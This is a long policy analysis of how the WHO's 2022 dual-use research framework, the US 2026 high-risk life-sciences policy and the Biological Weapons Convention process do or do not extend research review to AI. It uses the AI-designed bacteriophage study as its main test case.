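# AI in dual-use life-sciences governance: the WHO, the Biological Weapons Convention and national biosecurity strategies

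## What is dual-use research review, and what would it mean to extend it to AI research?

Dual-use research is scientific work done for peaceful ends whose results someone could also use deliberately to cause harm. The best-known cases come from the life sciences. For example, a study of how a virus evades the immune system may lead to a better vaccine, but it may also help someone who wants a more dangerous virus. Governments, research funders and universities respond with rules on dangerous pathogens, guidance for scientists and, in some countries, formal review of the riskiest projects. Since 2022, many of the texts that set out these arrangements have mentioned artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers now use AI models to predict and design biological molecules. These texts come from the World Health Organization (WHO), national governments and the countries bound by the 1972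 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological and toxin weapons. Their recommendations and requirements on AI differ considerably.

The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines much of the vocabulary in its glossary. Dual-use research is peaceful and beneficial research with the potential to produce knowledge, methods, products or technologies that people could intentionally misuse to endanger the health of humans, animals, plants or the environment. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a narrower class, which someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. Much of microbiology is dual-use in the wide sense, and no committee could examine all of it. The glossary also defines biorisk management, which covers biosafety (preventing accidents), laboratory biosecurity (preventing theft and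 misuse) and the oversight of dual-use research. It defines converging technologies as the merging of fields that began separately. In biosecurity texts, the phrase usually includes AI, chemistry and nanotechnology.

Research review is an assessment of a project's risks by someone who can ask for changes or refuse approval. It may take place before funding, during the work or before publication. The power to refuse separates review from advice. A scientist who thinks hard about misuse and adds a paragraph on it to a paper has done something useful, but it isn't review, because no one with that power has assessed the project.

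### How a review works

The US *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) clearly shows the parts of a review. It replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) in July 2026.

Any review needs a trigger, a test that picks out the few projects that need scrutiny. The older kind of trigger combines two lists. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that, under the 2024 policy, a project fell into Category 1 if it involved a listed agent or toxin and the researchers could reasonably anticipate a listed outcome, such as greater transmissibility or virulence. The 2026 policy keeps a list of seven outcomes but drops the list of agents. It covers research with any biological agent if the research carries a substantial risk of one of those outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The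 policy's name for such work is dangerous gain-of-function research. A list of agents is easy to apply and check, but it misses any agent that nobody thought to include. A test of risk can cover those agents too, but it relies more on the judgement of whoever applies it.

The scientist who leads the project must first decide, before applying for federal money, whether the work meets the definition, and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution helps analyze the risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members who know the life sciences and have no conflict of interest. The funding agency then checks the attestations and passes doubtful cases to a single national review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

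Review continues after a grant is awarded. The institution's committee reviews the project at least once a year, and if the work begins to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Review before publication is much weaker. Under the policy, journals "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly, but nothing requires them to.

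Reviewers' power under this system comes from funding. They can refuse a grant or require changes to the experiments as a condition of one. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose access to federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

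One project is a useful test of how all these arrangements apply to AI. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) reported the first complete virus genomes designed with generative AI and shown to work in the laboratory. Most of the team works at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in Palo Alto. They posted the work as a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it on 6 August 2026.

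Bacteriophages are viruses that infect only bacteria. The team used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from DNA sequences much as the model behind a chatbot learns patterns from text. They used ΦX174, a small bacteriophage that biologists have studied for decades, as the template and a harmless strain of the bacterium *E. coli* as the host. According to The Next Web's *‘The governance does not exist’*, the models produced roughly 700,000 candidate genomes. The team made nearly 300 of them, and 16 were working viruses. One had a genome only about 93% similar to any known natural one, and some guidelines treat similarity below 95% as a sign of a new species. The result of medical interest is that a mixture of the new viruses overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives could not.

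As precautions, the team used a virus that cannot infect people and a host that does not make people ill, kept their designs close to a well-understood natural template, and worked at the biosafety level appropriate to such organisms, with some additional measures. The most unusual precaution was that the developers of the Evo models had excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. King and colleagues report that this exclusion prevented the pretrained Evo 2 models from designing such viruses. They also advise future teams to consult safety and security professionals throughout a project.

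Laboratory safety rules already apply to experiments of this sort, but they did not govern the choice of what to leave out of the training data. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* described the safety measures as "largely voluntary". Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds and studies safeguards for biotechnology, told the magazine that developers who want to release such models responsibly often have no official guidance. The developers released Evo 2 openly, with its code, and as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out, a tool's use is harder to control once many people have copies.

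The bacteriophage work is one of two pieces of 2026 evidence that explain why governments worry about AI and biology. In a commentary published with the study, and quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote that generative AI can now be used to compose viral genomes, but that the governance to steer this ability safely does not exist. The other piece of evidence concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, with other executives and scientists, signed an open letter asking American lawmakers for mandatory screening and record-keeping of orders for synthetic DNA. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)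 reports that they saw "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has kept bad actors from biological weapons will stop being much of a barrier. The signatories know these models well, but their letter contains no measurement of the risk. Gavi notes that the bacteriophage study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus either. Tom Ellis of Imperial College London, quoted by The Next Web, said ΦX174 was the smallest and easiest genome to make and called the threat "very overblown" compared with altering an existing pathogen, which is simpler. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, told Scientific American that researchers do not have a good sense of how fast the capability is growing. The evidence that AI's biological capabilities are growing is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI can already be used to make a dangerous virus, and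 that uncertainty is an argument for reviewing projects as they come up.

### Four kinds of AI research

"AI research" can mean at least four activities, and the bacteriophage project involved three of them. The first is laboratory biology that uses AI tools, which the team did when they made the genomes and tested them on bacteria. The second is in silico research, which consists of computation alone, and the team did this when they generated and sifted candidates on a computer. The third is building biological AI models, which are trained on biological data to predict or design biological molecules. The earlier training of Evo 1 and Evo 2 was work of this kind. The term *biological design tools* means nearly the same thing, and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives as examples AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and RFdiffusion, which helps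 to design new ones. The fourth activity, building general-purpose models, played no part in the reported design work. It raises a different concern, that such a model might coach a person who lacks training in biology.

Using agents and experiments to decide which research needs review works well for laboratory biology. A proposal names an organism and describes what the scientists will do to it, and a reviewer can assess both whether a person or a model suggested the sequence. The United States Government takes this view in the 2026 policy, which applies whenever a proposal includes plans to create an agent that meets the definition, even if the design came from a computer.

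How well the trigger works still depends on its wording, as the bacteriophages show. A virus that attacks a harmless laboratory bacterium would not normally appear on a list of dangerous agents, so under a list-based trigger nobody would have had reason to review the project. The 2026 definition of a biological agent is broader and includes viruses that can cause death or disease in any living organism, which on a literal reading covers a virus that kills bacteria. The project would presumably still pass, because nobody expects it to do serious harm to society, but someone would have had to assess that risk first.

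A review trigger that depends on an organism is harder to apply to in silico research, which produces only a file. The same American policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or individual on a government list of concern. There is a reasonable case for drawing the line at physical creation, since a sequence on a screen infects nobody and a rule covering all computation on biological data would include a large part of modern biology. The case against is that someone else may use a published sequence to make the organism in a place where no reviewer will ever see a proposal, which would leave the design stage as the only chance to intervene. The policy itself counts information hazards among the possible harms to society, which is somewhat inconsistent with requiring an organism to trigger review.

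New designs also make lists less reliable, because a reviewer using a list asks whether something is a known dangerous agent or close to one. *From prompts to genomes* notes that a generated sequence may differ substantially from its natural relatives and still function, which makes similarity a poorer guide. Suppliers of synthetic DNA have already faced a version of this problem. Many check orders for dangerous sequences, but according to Scientific American, Microsoft found in 2025 that toxic protein sequences generated with AI could get past the checks, and developers then rushed out software patches. Screening orders is different from reviewing research, but both can miss new dangers if they rely only on resemblance to known ones.

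Reviewing the development of biological AI models is harder still, because the developer proposes no particular experiment and any harm depends on what later users do. Under the 2026 American policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. Experts can often judge that likelihood for an experiment on a known virus, but they may not be able to for a model because, as Berke told Scientific American, it is unclear how training data translate into capability. A model might need data on influenza viruses to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic strain, or a more general collection of viral genomes might be enough. If the general collection is enough, leaving out the obvious sequences would protect much less than it appears to.

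Without a common test, developers have set their own limits. Evo's developers excluded viruses of eukaryotes from its training data, and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered out viral sequences and a set of officially controlled agents. The public server for AlphaFold 3 refuses predictions for certain viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model for studying viruses, makes these comparisons and judges its own model's risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models that were trained on sequences from human pathogens, but argues that they pose substantially less risk than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis and do not write new genomes. Both arguments may well be right, but the first rests mainly on what went into the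 model and the second on what comes out of it, and both teams were assessing their own work.

General-purpose models are the furthest from meeting the existing conditions for review. A company that trains a model on ordinary text is not proposing life-sciences research, and it probably isn't filing a grant application that would require an attestation. The company mostly chooses its own safeguards, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, describes those on the most advanced models as mostly voluntary.

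Extending research review to these activities would therefore require changes to what triggers a review, who conducts it and when. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Scientific American that the challenge is to connect existing governance to "the new upstream capability to design biology digitally." For a model, the trigger would have to refer to something other than an organism, such as the training data or what the finished model can do. The reviewers would need to understand machine learning. The 2026 American policy does not include it in the fields of expertise it names for its national review body, although it does include cybersecurity and the body may add others. Timing would also matter more, because a laboratory can halt an experiment halfway but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even for ordinary papers,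 review at publication may come too late. The bacteriophage results had been public for about eleven months when *Science* printed them.

The reviewers would also need something to withhold, and Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues have suggested data. Under their proposal, as Scientific American describes it, developers would have tiered access to data that could teach a model how to make viruses more transmissible, more virulent or more resistant to treatment. The tiers would be modelled on the biosafety levels that confine the most dangerous pathogens to a few laboratories. Whoever decided on access could then refuse it, much as a funding agency can refuse funding. The proposal suits biological AI models better than general-purpose ones, whose developers draw on far more than specialised biological data, and it would do little about sequences that are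 already public.

### Four degrees of coverage

Because the phrase covers so many activities, a policy text can mention AI without changing anything about AI research. A text can cover AI to four degrees, by naming it, calling for it to be monitored, encouraging review of AI research, or requiring that review.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports an example of naming the issue: the chair of the group preparing recommendations to strengthen the BWC told delegates in Geneva in August 2026 that the convergence of AI and biology "is creating new security challenges". The US government's 2026 policy goes a little further, to monitoring, by stating that a White House office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. The US government's 2024 policy used encouragement, covering in silico models under the heading "Voluntary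 Guidance". The 2026 policy also requires federally funded scientists to submit a plan to build a computer-designed agent for review if the work could amount to dangerous gain-of-function research.

The 2026 policy thus appears at two different degrees because it requires review of some laboratory biology that uses AI tools and provides for monitoring of in silico research. A single grade for a whole document would hide this difference, so it is more useful to ask which of the four kinds of work each provision covers.

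The value of a provision also depends on the authority of the body that adopts it. The WHO advises governments, which break no rule if they ignore its 2022 framework. According to its foreword, the framework is a starting point that countries and others will need to adapt to their own circumstances. The BWC binds the countries that have joined it, known as States Parties, but it reaches laboratories and companies only through national measures. Its Working Group operates by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a text that almost all the others support. CBW Events reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly favoured the direction of the group's draft report in August 2026, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Only national governments can bind researchers directly, through legislation or the conditions they attach to grants. Grant conditions are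 quicker to impose, but they bind only the recipients. According to a footnote in the 2026 American policy, ending dangerous gain-of-function research at every American institution, including the privately funded ones, would take further legislation.

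## What does the WHO's 2022 framework say about AI?

The WHO wrote its 2022 framework for all its member countries, including the many that have no rules of their own on dual-use research. The framework mentions AI in about a dozen places across an executive summary and 113 pages of main text, usually in a sentence or less. Its scope covers a wide range of AI research, but the WHO makes only mild requests about what people should do with research that falls within it.

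### How the WHO made the framework

The framework builds on the WHO's 2010 guidance, *Responsible life sciences research for global health security*, which dealt with infectious agents and toxins. That guidance already used the idea of biorisk management, based on research excellence, ethics, biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. The 2022 framework makes the oversight of dual-use research a separate pillar and extends the subject to "life sciences and converging fields". The extension reflects a concern that research can lead to harm even when it involves no pathogen. Neuroscience is a recurring example, because knowledge that helps to treat Parkinson's disease might also help someone to manipulate how people think or behave. AI is one of several other examples, along with gene drives (genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population), nanoparticles and large health databases.

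Work on the framework began in 2020 with three meetings, one with science academies and councils, one with editors and publishers, and one with research funders. A consultation on scope and terminology in March 2021 led to three working groups, on values and principles, on the tools of governance, and on education and awareness. After a second consultation that September, the WHO added two more groups. One wrote the glossary and combined the earlier groups' work, and the other devised scenarios to test the result. In February 2022 the WHO put a draft online for three weeks of public comment, then sent it to outside reviewers. Cozier (2022), in *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits*, reported that the WHO launched the framework in September 2022 and described it as the first global, technical and normative framework in this area.

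The working groups' members came from universities, medical research councils, science academies, governments and UN bodies. None of the affiliations the WHO lists is an AI company or a computer science department. Some members did know the subject, including Filippa Lentzos, rapporteur for the group on values, who had co-written a 2022 paper on the dual use of AI in drug discovery that the framework cites. But as far as the list shows, nobody who builds AI models professionally helped write the guidance, which may be one reason its tools suit laboratories so much better than software.

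### The passages on AI

AI appears in the framework most often as an example of convergence, the merging of the life sciences with other fields. In the executive summary and introduction, the WHO explains why the governance of risky research lags behind the research itself: biotechnology is spreading quickly, many countries have no structures for overseeing it, scientists are often unaware of the risks, and the life sciences are merging with fields such as chemistry, AI and nanotechnology. New risks can arise where these fields meet, and existing rules do not necessarily cover them. The second chapter, on gaps in governance, repeats the point and concludes that "the scope of governance needs to be broadened" to the areas of overlap. This is the closest the framework comes to calling for new oversight of AI research, but the sentence doesn't specify who should broaden governance or what the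 new governance would consist of.

Only three passages describe harms that AI itself might help cause. The introduction warns that someone could misuse drug-discovery AI to identify toxic molecules. Such models predict which compounds are harmful so that developers can avoid them, but the same predictions could help someone looking for harmful ones. The second chapter raises the role of AI in cyberwarfare and information warfare, including the automated production of fake text and video. A box on what a comprehensive governance system should contain adds that the convergence of AI with biotechnology may make AI-enabled cyberattacks easier.

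These were reasonable concerns in 2022, but the discussion now centers on models that could design a virus or help an untrained person make a weapon. None of the three passages covers either possibility. Just before the sentence on toxic molecules, the WHO warns in the introduction that advances in synthetic biology could lead to new pathogens made from synthetic DNA, but it does not connect that danger with AI. Three years later, the bacteriophage team showed the connection by using AI to design harmless viruses.

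The WHO's criticism of how the term "dual-use research" is used has wider implications than any of these passages. The WHO observes that people have mostly applied the term to the deliberate misuse of dangerous pathogens. This leaves out other sources of risk, such as techniques and platforms that make research easier, and neighbouring fields that include AI, automation and bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer). The criticism also applies to any rule that requires review only for work on certain organisms. The WHO proposes grouping all these risks under biorisk management. But its own definition of dual-use research, on the page before the criticism, still refers to research in the life sciences, so the new heading does less to bring in the neighbouring fields than one would expect from the criticism.

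The framework's other mentions of AI add little. Its list of some thirty documents and tools for identifying or managing dual-use research includes a 2020 paper by O'Brien and Nelson on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. The WHO also credits its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health with "relevant insights" and quotes from it in the chapter on values, but the quotation is a general remark about weighing one ethical principle against another and is not specific to AI.

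According to the executive summary, the chapter on tools is meant to reach people in fields that intersect with the life sciences, such as AI and computer science. The chapter suggests actions for ten groups, from governments and scientists to educators and civil society. AI developers are not among them, and its only reference to AI is the one about cyberattacks.

### Which kinds of AI research the scope covers

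The WHO says that its main concern in the framework is the risk from "health-related" life-sciences research. It notes that AI, machine learning and deep learning are converging with the life sciences and can affect health-related research, and therefore concludes that the framework covers pathogens and experiments of concern and "other life sciences research activities with dual-use potential". Read strictly, this conclusion includes AI only where the work is itself life-sciences research. The phrase about converging fields, in the methods section, is broader. The glossary falls between the two, since it limits dual-use research to work in the life sciences but adds that "the principles are also applicable to other scientific fields".

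Much therefore depends on what counts as a life science. The glossary defines the term broadly, as all sciences that deal with living organisms or their products, and gives genomics, proteomics (the large-scale study of proteins) and bioinformatics as examples. Laboratory biology that uses AI tools plainly qualifies. In silico (computer-based) research on biological sequences should qualify too, because it is bioinformatics and because the WHO counts knowledge, information and methods among the things people could misuse. The framework is broader here than the 2026 American policy, which excludes most purely computational work.

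The framework arguably covers biological AI models too. Training a model on genomes is hard to distinguish from bioinformatics, and the finished model is a method or technology that someone could misuse. The WHO also wants scientists from outside biology to take part in governance if they "use biological knowledge, expertise, data, materials and technologies", which fairly describes the machine-learning engineers who build such models. The objection that a general model of proteins is not "health-related" research looks weak, because the WHO counts damage to animals, plants and the environment as harm, and its examples of places where risks arise range from pharmaceutical companies to do-it-yourself laboratories.

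The WHO also considers large collections of health and genetic data to have dual-use potential of their own, and treats keeping them secure as an integral part of biorisk management. Developers need such collections to train biological AI models, so whoever controls a collection could in principle decide which developers may use it. Bloomfield and colleagues have since proposed tiers of access that would work roughly this way. The WHO wants safeguards against the harmful use of data, but its framework does not discuss model training as one of the uses that might need them.

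General-purpose models are outside the framework's scope on any ordinary reading, even though its glossary defines the life sciences broadly. The framework describes its principles as applicable to other sciences, so people in those sciences can borrow them, but it does not cover their work. The warning about fake text and video is the only passage that describes something a general-purpose model might do. It concerns information warfare and does not suggest that a model might help with biology.

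### What the WHO asks people to do

The WHO sets out six steps for research within the framework's scope. Users should gather information about risks and benefits, identify the values and goals at stake, work out who else is involved, choose tools to reduce the risks, put them into practice, and review how well they work. Seven checklists adapt these steps to national governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and the private sector. Most items are questions for the user to answer, and no item mentions AI.

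Governments have the largest role, because the WHO holds them "ultimately responsible" for setting standards. The WHO asks whether they have laws or guidelines on biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use research, whether they require risk assessments, and whether their rules cover both private and public institutions. It also asks whether they keep an inventory of the dual-use research in facilities under their jurisdiction. A government might decide to include biological AI models in that inventory, but nothing in the wording points to them, and the companion question about an inventory of pathogens and toxins suggests that the WHO had laboratories in mind.

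The advice on how to design rules is more useful for AI. The WHO warns that lists of dangerous agents and techniques quickly go out of date, and suggests flexible systems based on risk assessment. One example is the British system for genetic modification, which requires organisations to have an internal committee that reviews research and can refuse permission. The choice of example shows that the WHO regards a power of refusal as legitimate. The WHO also suggests that oversight should cover privately funded research, noting that even countries with rules on dual-use research often apply them only to publicly funded work. This could matter more for AI than any passage that mentions it, since companies do much of the work on AI.

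The WHO asks scientists to assess the risks of a project before they begin, including whether a different method or organism would be safer and whether anyone could misuse the resulting "information, data and research methods". Their institution then has to decide whether it agrees with the assessment and answer the question "Should the research be conducted?", which amounts to a review if it is prepared to answer no. The WHO suggests that existing biosafety committees or research ethics committees could take on dual-use questions. That would be an inexpensive way to start, but biosafety committees specialise in containing organisms and ethics committees in protecting human and animal subjects, and neither would normally need a member who understands how a model learns from data.

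The WHO asks funders whether their application forms require applicants to consider misuse, whether they have a process for reviewing the risks, and whether they can require precautions as a condition of a grant. It says publishers should have a policy for spotting manuscripts that contain data or methods others could foreseeably misuse. After weighing the risks and benefits, publishers might publish a paper in full, delay it, or publish it alongside opinion pieces. The WHO also accepts that on rare occasions a paper may need changes or should not appear in full. These options suit experiments better than AI models, because a paper describing a biological AI model may be harmless even when the model is not, and its developers can release the model separately. The publishers' checklist has no question about releasing a model or its code.

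The WHO asks funders and publishers whether they have a system to protect the careers of researchers who withhold results because of possible misuse. The same question would transfer easily to AI. Developers who leave viruses out of their training data or decide against releasing a model similarly give up some performance or recognition, and they currently have little to gain by it.

An AI company could fit the WHO's definition of the private sector, which covers organisations outside government control that develop commercial products or provide research services, so it would presumably use the private-sector checklist. However, the WHO's examples all come from biology and include drug makers, agricultural biotechnology firms, suppliers of laboratory equipment and companies that make synthetic DNA. Many of the checklist's questions concern a "proposed work or order", and companies should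 check that a customer is genuine. The item closest to review is whether the company has appointed a biosafety officer or set up a biosafety and biosecurity committee to oversee the work.

No checklist item would therefore make an AI developer seek review. A university group building a biological AI model might face review if its institution chose to apply the general questions to computational work. A company would first have to conclude that the checklist was meant for companies like itself. The WHO's advice to people whose situation fits none of the checklists is to "design your own checklist" from the existing questions. An AI developer who did this would both choose and answer the questions, and nobody would be in a position to refuse approval.

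### The scenarios

In an annex, the WHO uses seven invented scenarios to test the framework against what it calls plausible futures. Their titles are gene therapy, neurobiology, DNA synthesis, mutational scanning, a mobile public health laboratory, gene drive, and international collaboration on high-consequence pathogens. None is titled as an AI scenario. The gene therapy, neurobiology and DNA synthesis scenarios are about laboratory work and do not involve AI.

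The scenario on mutational scanning comes closer to involving AI. A researcher at a private company makes many variants of a pathogen, grows them in the presence of an antibody treatment, and records which mutations let the pathogen escape. The researcher sends the data to a protein engineer at a government institute in another country, who uses a computer to design new antibodies. When the two submit their method to a journal, a reviewer worries that someone could use the details to undermine existing treatments. The WHO doesn't describe the design software, so it is unclear whether the engineer uses AI. Its questions are about the publication, the funding and the collaboration.

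Its risk analysis would nevertheless apply to a biological AI model with very few changes. The WHO distinguishes between the dangers of the information the project produces, the variants and the method. If the researchers' method is easy to copy, other people might apply it to other pathogens. A released model raises the same worry because its users can direct it at targets its developers never considered. The scenario also shows how work can escape oversight when it moves from a company to a public body and from one country to another. The WHO recommends that at least one of the institutions involved review the risk assessment, and that national laws apply to all life-sciences research, whether or not it is publicly funded.

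### Does the framework extend review to AI?

The framework is arguably broad enough to cover AI already. It includes bioinformatics in the life sciences and information and methods in dual-use research, and the WHO says that governance must expand into the areas where biology meets other disciplines. The values chapter calls for a "multidisciplinary review process" to judge whether a project's risks are in proportion to its benefits, whether a less risky form of research would do, and whether to change the design or the plans for publication. All of this could apply to a genome language model without amendment. The WHO's later publicity lends some support to this reading, since WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* opens with the convergence of the life sciences, biotechnology and AI.

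However, the WHO states that it does not intend the framework to be prescriptive or to set particular standards, and the checklists carry a similar disclaimer. The framework therefore cannot by itself extend review to a new field. A government, funder or institution would have to decide to do that.

The WHO's advice on pathogens is as voluntary as its advice on AI, but it gives more practical help. For work on microbes, the WHO passes on a list of seven experiments of concern from a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, including making a vaccine ineffective, increasing a pathogen's transmissibility and helping it to evade diagnosis. A committee could use that list immediately. The framework has no comparable list for AI models, gives no example of an institution that reviews them, and does not suggest what a reviewer should look for in training data. A government that wanted to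 review AI research could cite the framework in support, but another could conscientiously answer every question in the framework's checklist without considering AI, and the WHO would have no grounds for complaint. The narrower reading therefore better describes what the framework does in practice, at least until the WHO carries out the review it promised for three to five years after publication.

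On the four degrees of coverage, the WHO's framework names AI and calls for monitoring by recommending horizon scans and similar methods for spotting risks where technologies converge. It encourages review of life-sciences research in general, which by implication includes laboratory work with AI tools, in silico research and the building of biological AI models. For general-purpose models, it only names the technology. The framework does not require any review.

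All three parts of the bacteriophage project count as life-sciences research with a medical purpose, so the framework covers it. The team and Evo's developers had in effect answered two of the WHO's main questions by choosing a safe organism and limiting what the models could learn. But the framework didn't assign anyone to check those choices, and a less careful team could have skipped the questions without breaking any rule.

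## What has the WHO done about AI and dual-use research since 2022?

In its 2022 framework, the World Health Organization promised to evaluate new developments about three to five years after publication, or between September 2025 and September 2027. More than half of that period has now passed. The bacteriophage team posted its preprint in September 2025, so AI that can design working viruses would be an obvious subject for the evaluation.

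There is little sign that a revision has begun. In May 2026 the WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, the web page of the programme responsible for the framework, listed the 2022 edition and no successor. A supplement the WHO published in February 2026 treats the 2022 text as current and does not mention a revision, so it does not indicate whether one would cover AI. The programme's page features a detailed study of neurotechnology, another field of concern in the framework, but no equivalent study of AI and biology. The WHO could still keep its promise in the remaining months, and it could evaluate new developments without rewriting the framework.

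### The advisory group

A panel of 20 outside experts, which first met in January 2024, is the body best placed to raise AI with the WHO. According to the WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, the members advise on biorisks, on advances in the life sciences and related technologies, and on the governance of dual-use research. They also identify gaps and recommend priorities. If the WHO asks, they may advise on a reporting mechanism for these risks. They have no authority over any laboratory or company, so they cannot review or stop a project.

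The expertise the WHO wanted on the panel included disciplines associated with the life sciences, such as AI, chemistry and nanotechnology. The members it appointed include an epidemiologist at Harvard, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory, a law professor at Tianjin University and several biosafety officials. None of the 19 posts listed beside members' names is in AI or computer science. Members may have expertise that their job titles don't show, but the framework's working groups had the same gap, and the WHO had a chance to fill it with this panel.

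The WHO (2024) lists four working groups in its report of the panel's June 2024 meeting. They deal with advances in science and technology, putting biorisk management into practice, education and training, and support for oversight. AI would fit most naturally with the first group, and a proposal to review AI research with the last. The four groups shared 35 minutes of the agenda, in closed session. A three-day meeting in Geneva that April had allowed more time. The WHO lists reports for five meetings. The most recent took place in January 2025, eight months before the bacteriophage preprint, so none of the reports could have responded to it.

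### The questions and answers of February 2026

The panel's working group on education and training led work on the supplement, which the WHO published on 5 February 2026. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) has seven questions, on governments, laboratory leaders, research institutions, biodefence scientists, publishers, companies, and the public and young people. None of the answers mentions AI or research done by computer.

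The more general passages could be stretched to cover AI. The WHO observes that science often moves faster than regulation, and it tells governments to anticipate new challenges, update their biorisk strategies regularly and guard against the misuse of "biological knowledge, materials, technologies, and tools". The specific advice, however, is about laboratories, whose leaders should assess how dangerous and transmissible their organisms are, as well as the potential for misuse. The answer on the private sector is addressed to companies "operating in the life sciences domain", so an AI developer would again have to decide whether that included it.

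The supplement does not replace the 2022 text, which names AI repeatedly, and a group concerned with training had no particular reason to settle a question of scope. Its omission of AI therefore does not show that the WHO now considers AI outside the framework. But the omission matters more than it would in most documents, because the WHO says it wrote the supplement to help actors who are "less-developed in the Framework". That description fits AI developers very well, since the framework suggests no actions for them.

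In its answer on biodefence, the WHO acknowledges that the framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research, but states that the framework's tools and checklists are "equally applicable" to the people who do it. One similar sentence about people who build biological AI models would have removed much of the doubt about whether the framework covers them. Without it, universities have no clearer guidance than they had in 2022 on whether they should review such models.

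In February 2026 the WHO also described a Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool as forthcoming. It presents the tool, together with case studies and an online course, as an aid to governments writing laws and guidelines, and does not mention any provisions on AI. The tool would be a sensible place for them. If it included a question about who in a country reviews biological AI models, every government that used it would have to name the reviewer or say that there is none.

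### The pilot in Uganda

Uganda volunteered to pilot the framework after a regional workshop in Nairobi in January 2023. WHO Africa reports that the Office of the Prime Minister coordinated the pilot, with WHO support and Canadian funding, and that most of the work took place between October 2023 and March 2024. The pilot's report mentions AI only in its opening sections, as part of the rationale. The science minister, Monica Musenero, describes it in the foreword as one of the innovations driving the life sciences, the WHO's representative in Uganda opens the preface with it, and the executive summary mentions it once.

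The pilot began with a survey of 36 organisations, including universities, hospitals, ministries and drug companies. Those with dual-use research of concern had to classify it as medicine, biotechnology and genetic engineering, agriculture and the environment, security and defence, or "other". A team training a model on genomes might have picked biotechnology or "other", and the results would not have shown that AI was involved. The questions on precautions mostly concerned topics such as access to biological materials, containment and waste.

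Three workshops followed, with 160 participants in all. At the second, technical specialists listed national bodies and their roles in governing dual-use research. The list includes the Civil Aviation Authority, the Atomic Energy Council and the water company, but no ministry or agency whose main business is computing. The specialists also asked for ways to regulate unchecked work by herbalists and do-it-yourself biologists, who presumably seemed a more pressing concern in Uganda than AI developers.

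Nobody reviewed any research during the pilot, whether on AI or anything else. WHO Africa explains that money was short and that the project covered only introducing the framework and raising awareness of it. At the start, four in five of the organisations surveyed did not know the framework, and more than half reported a poor understanding of dual-use research. Even so, 83% believed that they were doing some. Because many respondents were new to the idea, this high figure probably reflects how broad the definition is more than how much risky work goes on in Uganda. According to the WHO's *Uganda takes the lead* (2023), participants at the first workshop agreed that the framework addressed their concerns, but they had not yet used it on a project.

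The plans that came out of the pilot matter more for AI than the pilot itself. Uganda had no law or policy for monitoring dual-use research. Under the plans, the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology would make sure that research ethics and biosafety committees consider it, and officials proposed making the WHO's training a condition for approving research protocols. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, describes the WHO's online course as a three-hour introduction that requires no prior knowledge, so it could hardly prepare a committee to assess a genome language model. But if Uganda carries out the plans, it will have reviewers who can refuse approval, and it could later ask them to look at AI. Many countries are at a similar stage and would need to set up review of dual-use research before extending it to new areas such as AI.

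The WHO's work elsewhere has also concentrated on raising awareness. Its *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025) describes an online meeting for India in December 2024, where 66 laboratory scientists and other experts learned about the framework and the WHO's support for biosafety in national laboratories.

### Publishers, pathogen data and laboratories

AI came up more directly when the WHO met journal editors, journal publishers and a preprint publisher on 30 September 2025, about two weeks after the bacteriophage preprint. The WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises the discussion. Participants compared how journals already screen papers, such as through author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating difficult cases. They said AI makes screening harder, as do conflicting definitions of dual-use research and researchers'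 lack of awareness. They concluded that journals need more expertise in emerging fields and better management of "sensitive data and code".

The point about code goes beyond the framework's checklist for publishers. Editors can also refuse a paper, so of all the WHO's activities on dual-use research since 2022, this meeting came closest to the review of AI research. But its conclusions are only recommendations from a discussion. Participants were also rightly worried about alternative routes to publication, since an author can post a rejected paper elsewhere. In its advice to publishers in the questions and answers four months later, the WHO noted that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research and directed them to the 2022 checklist, but did not mention code.

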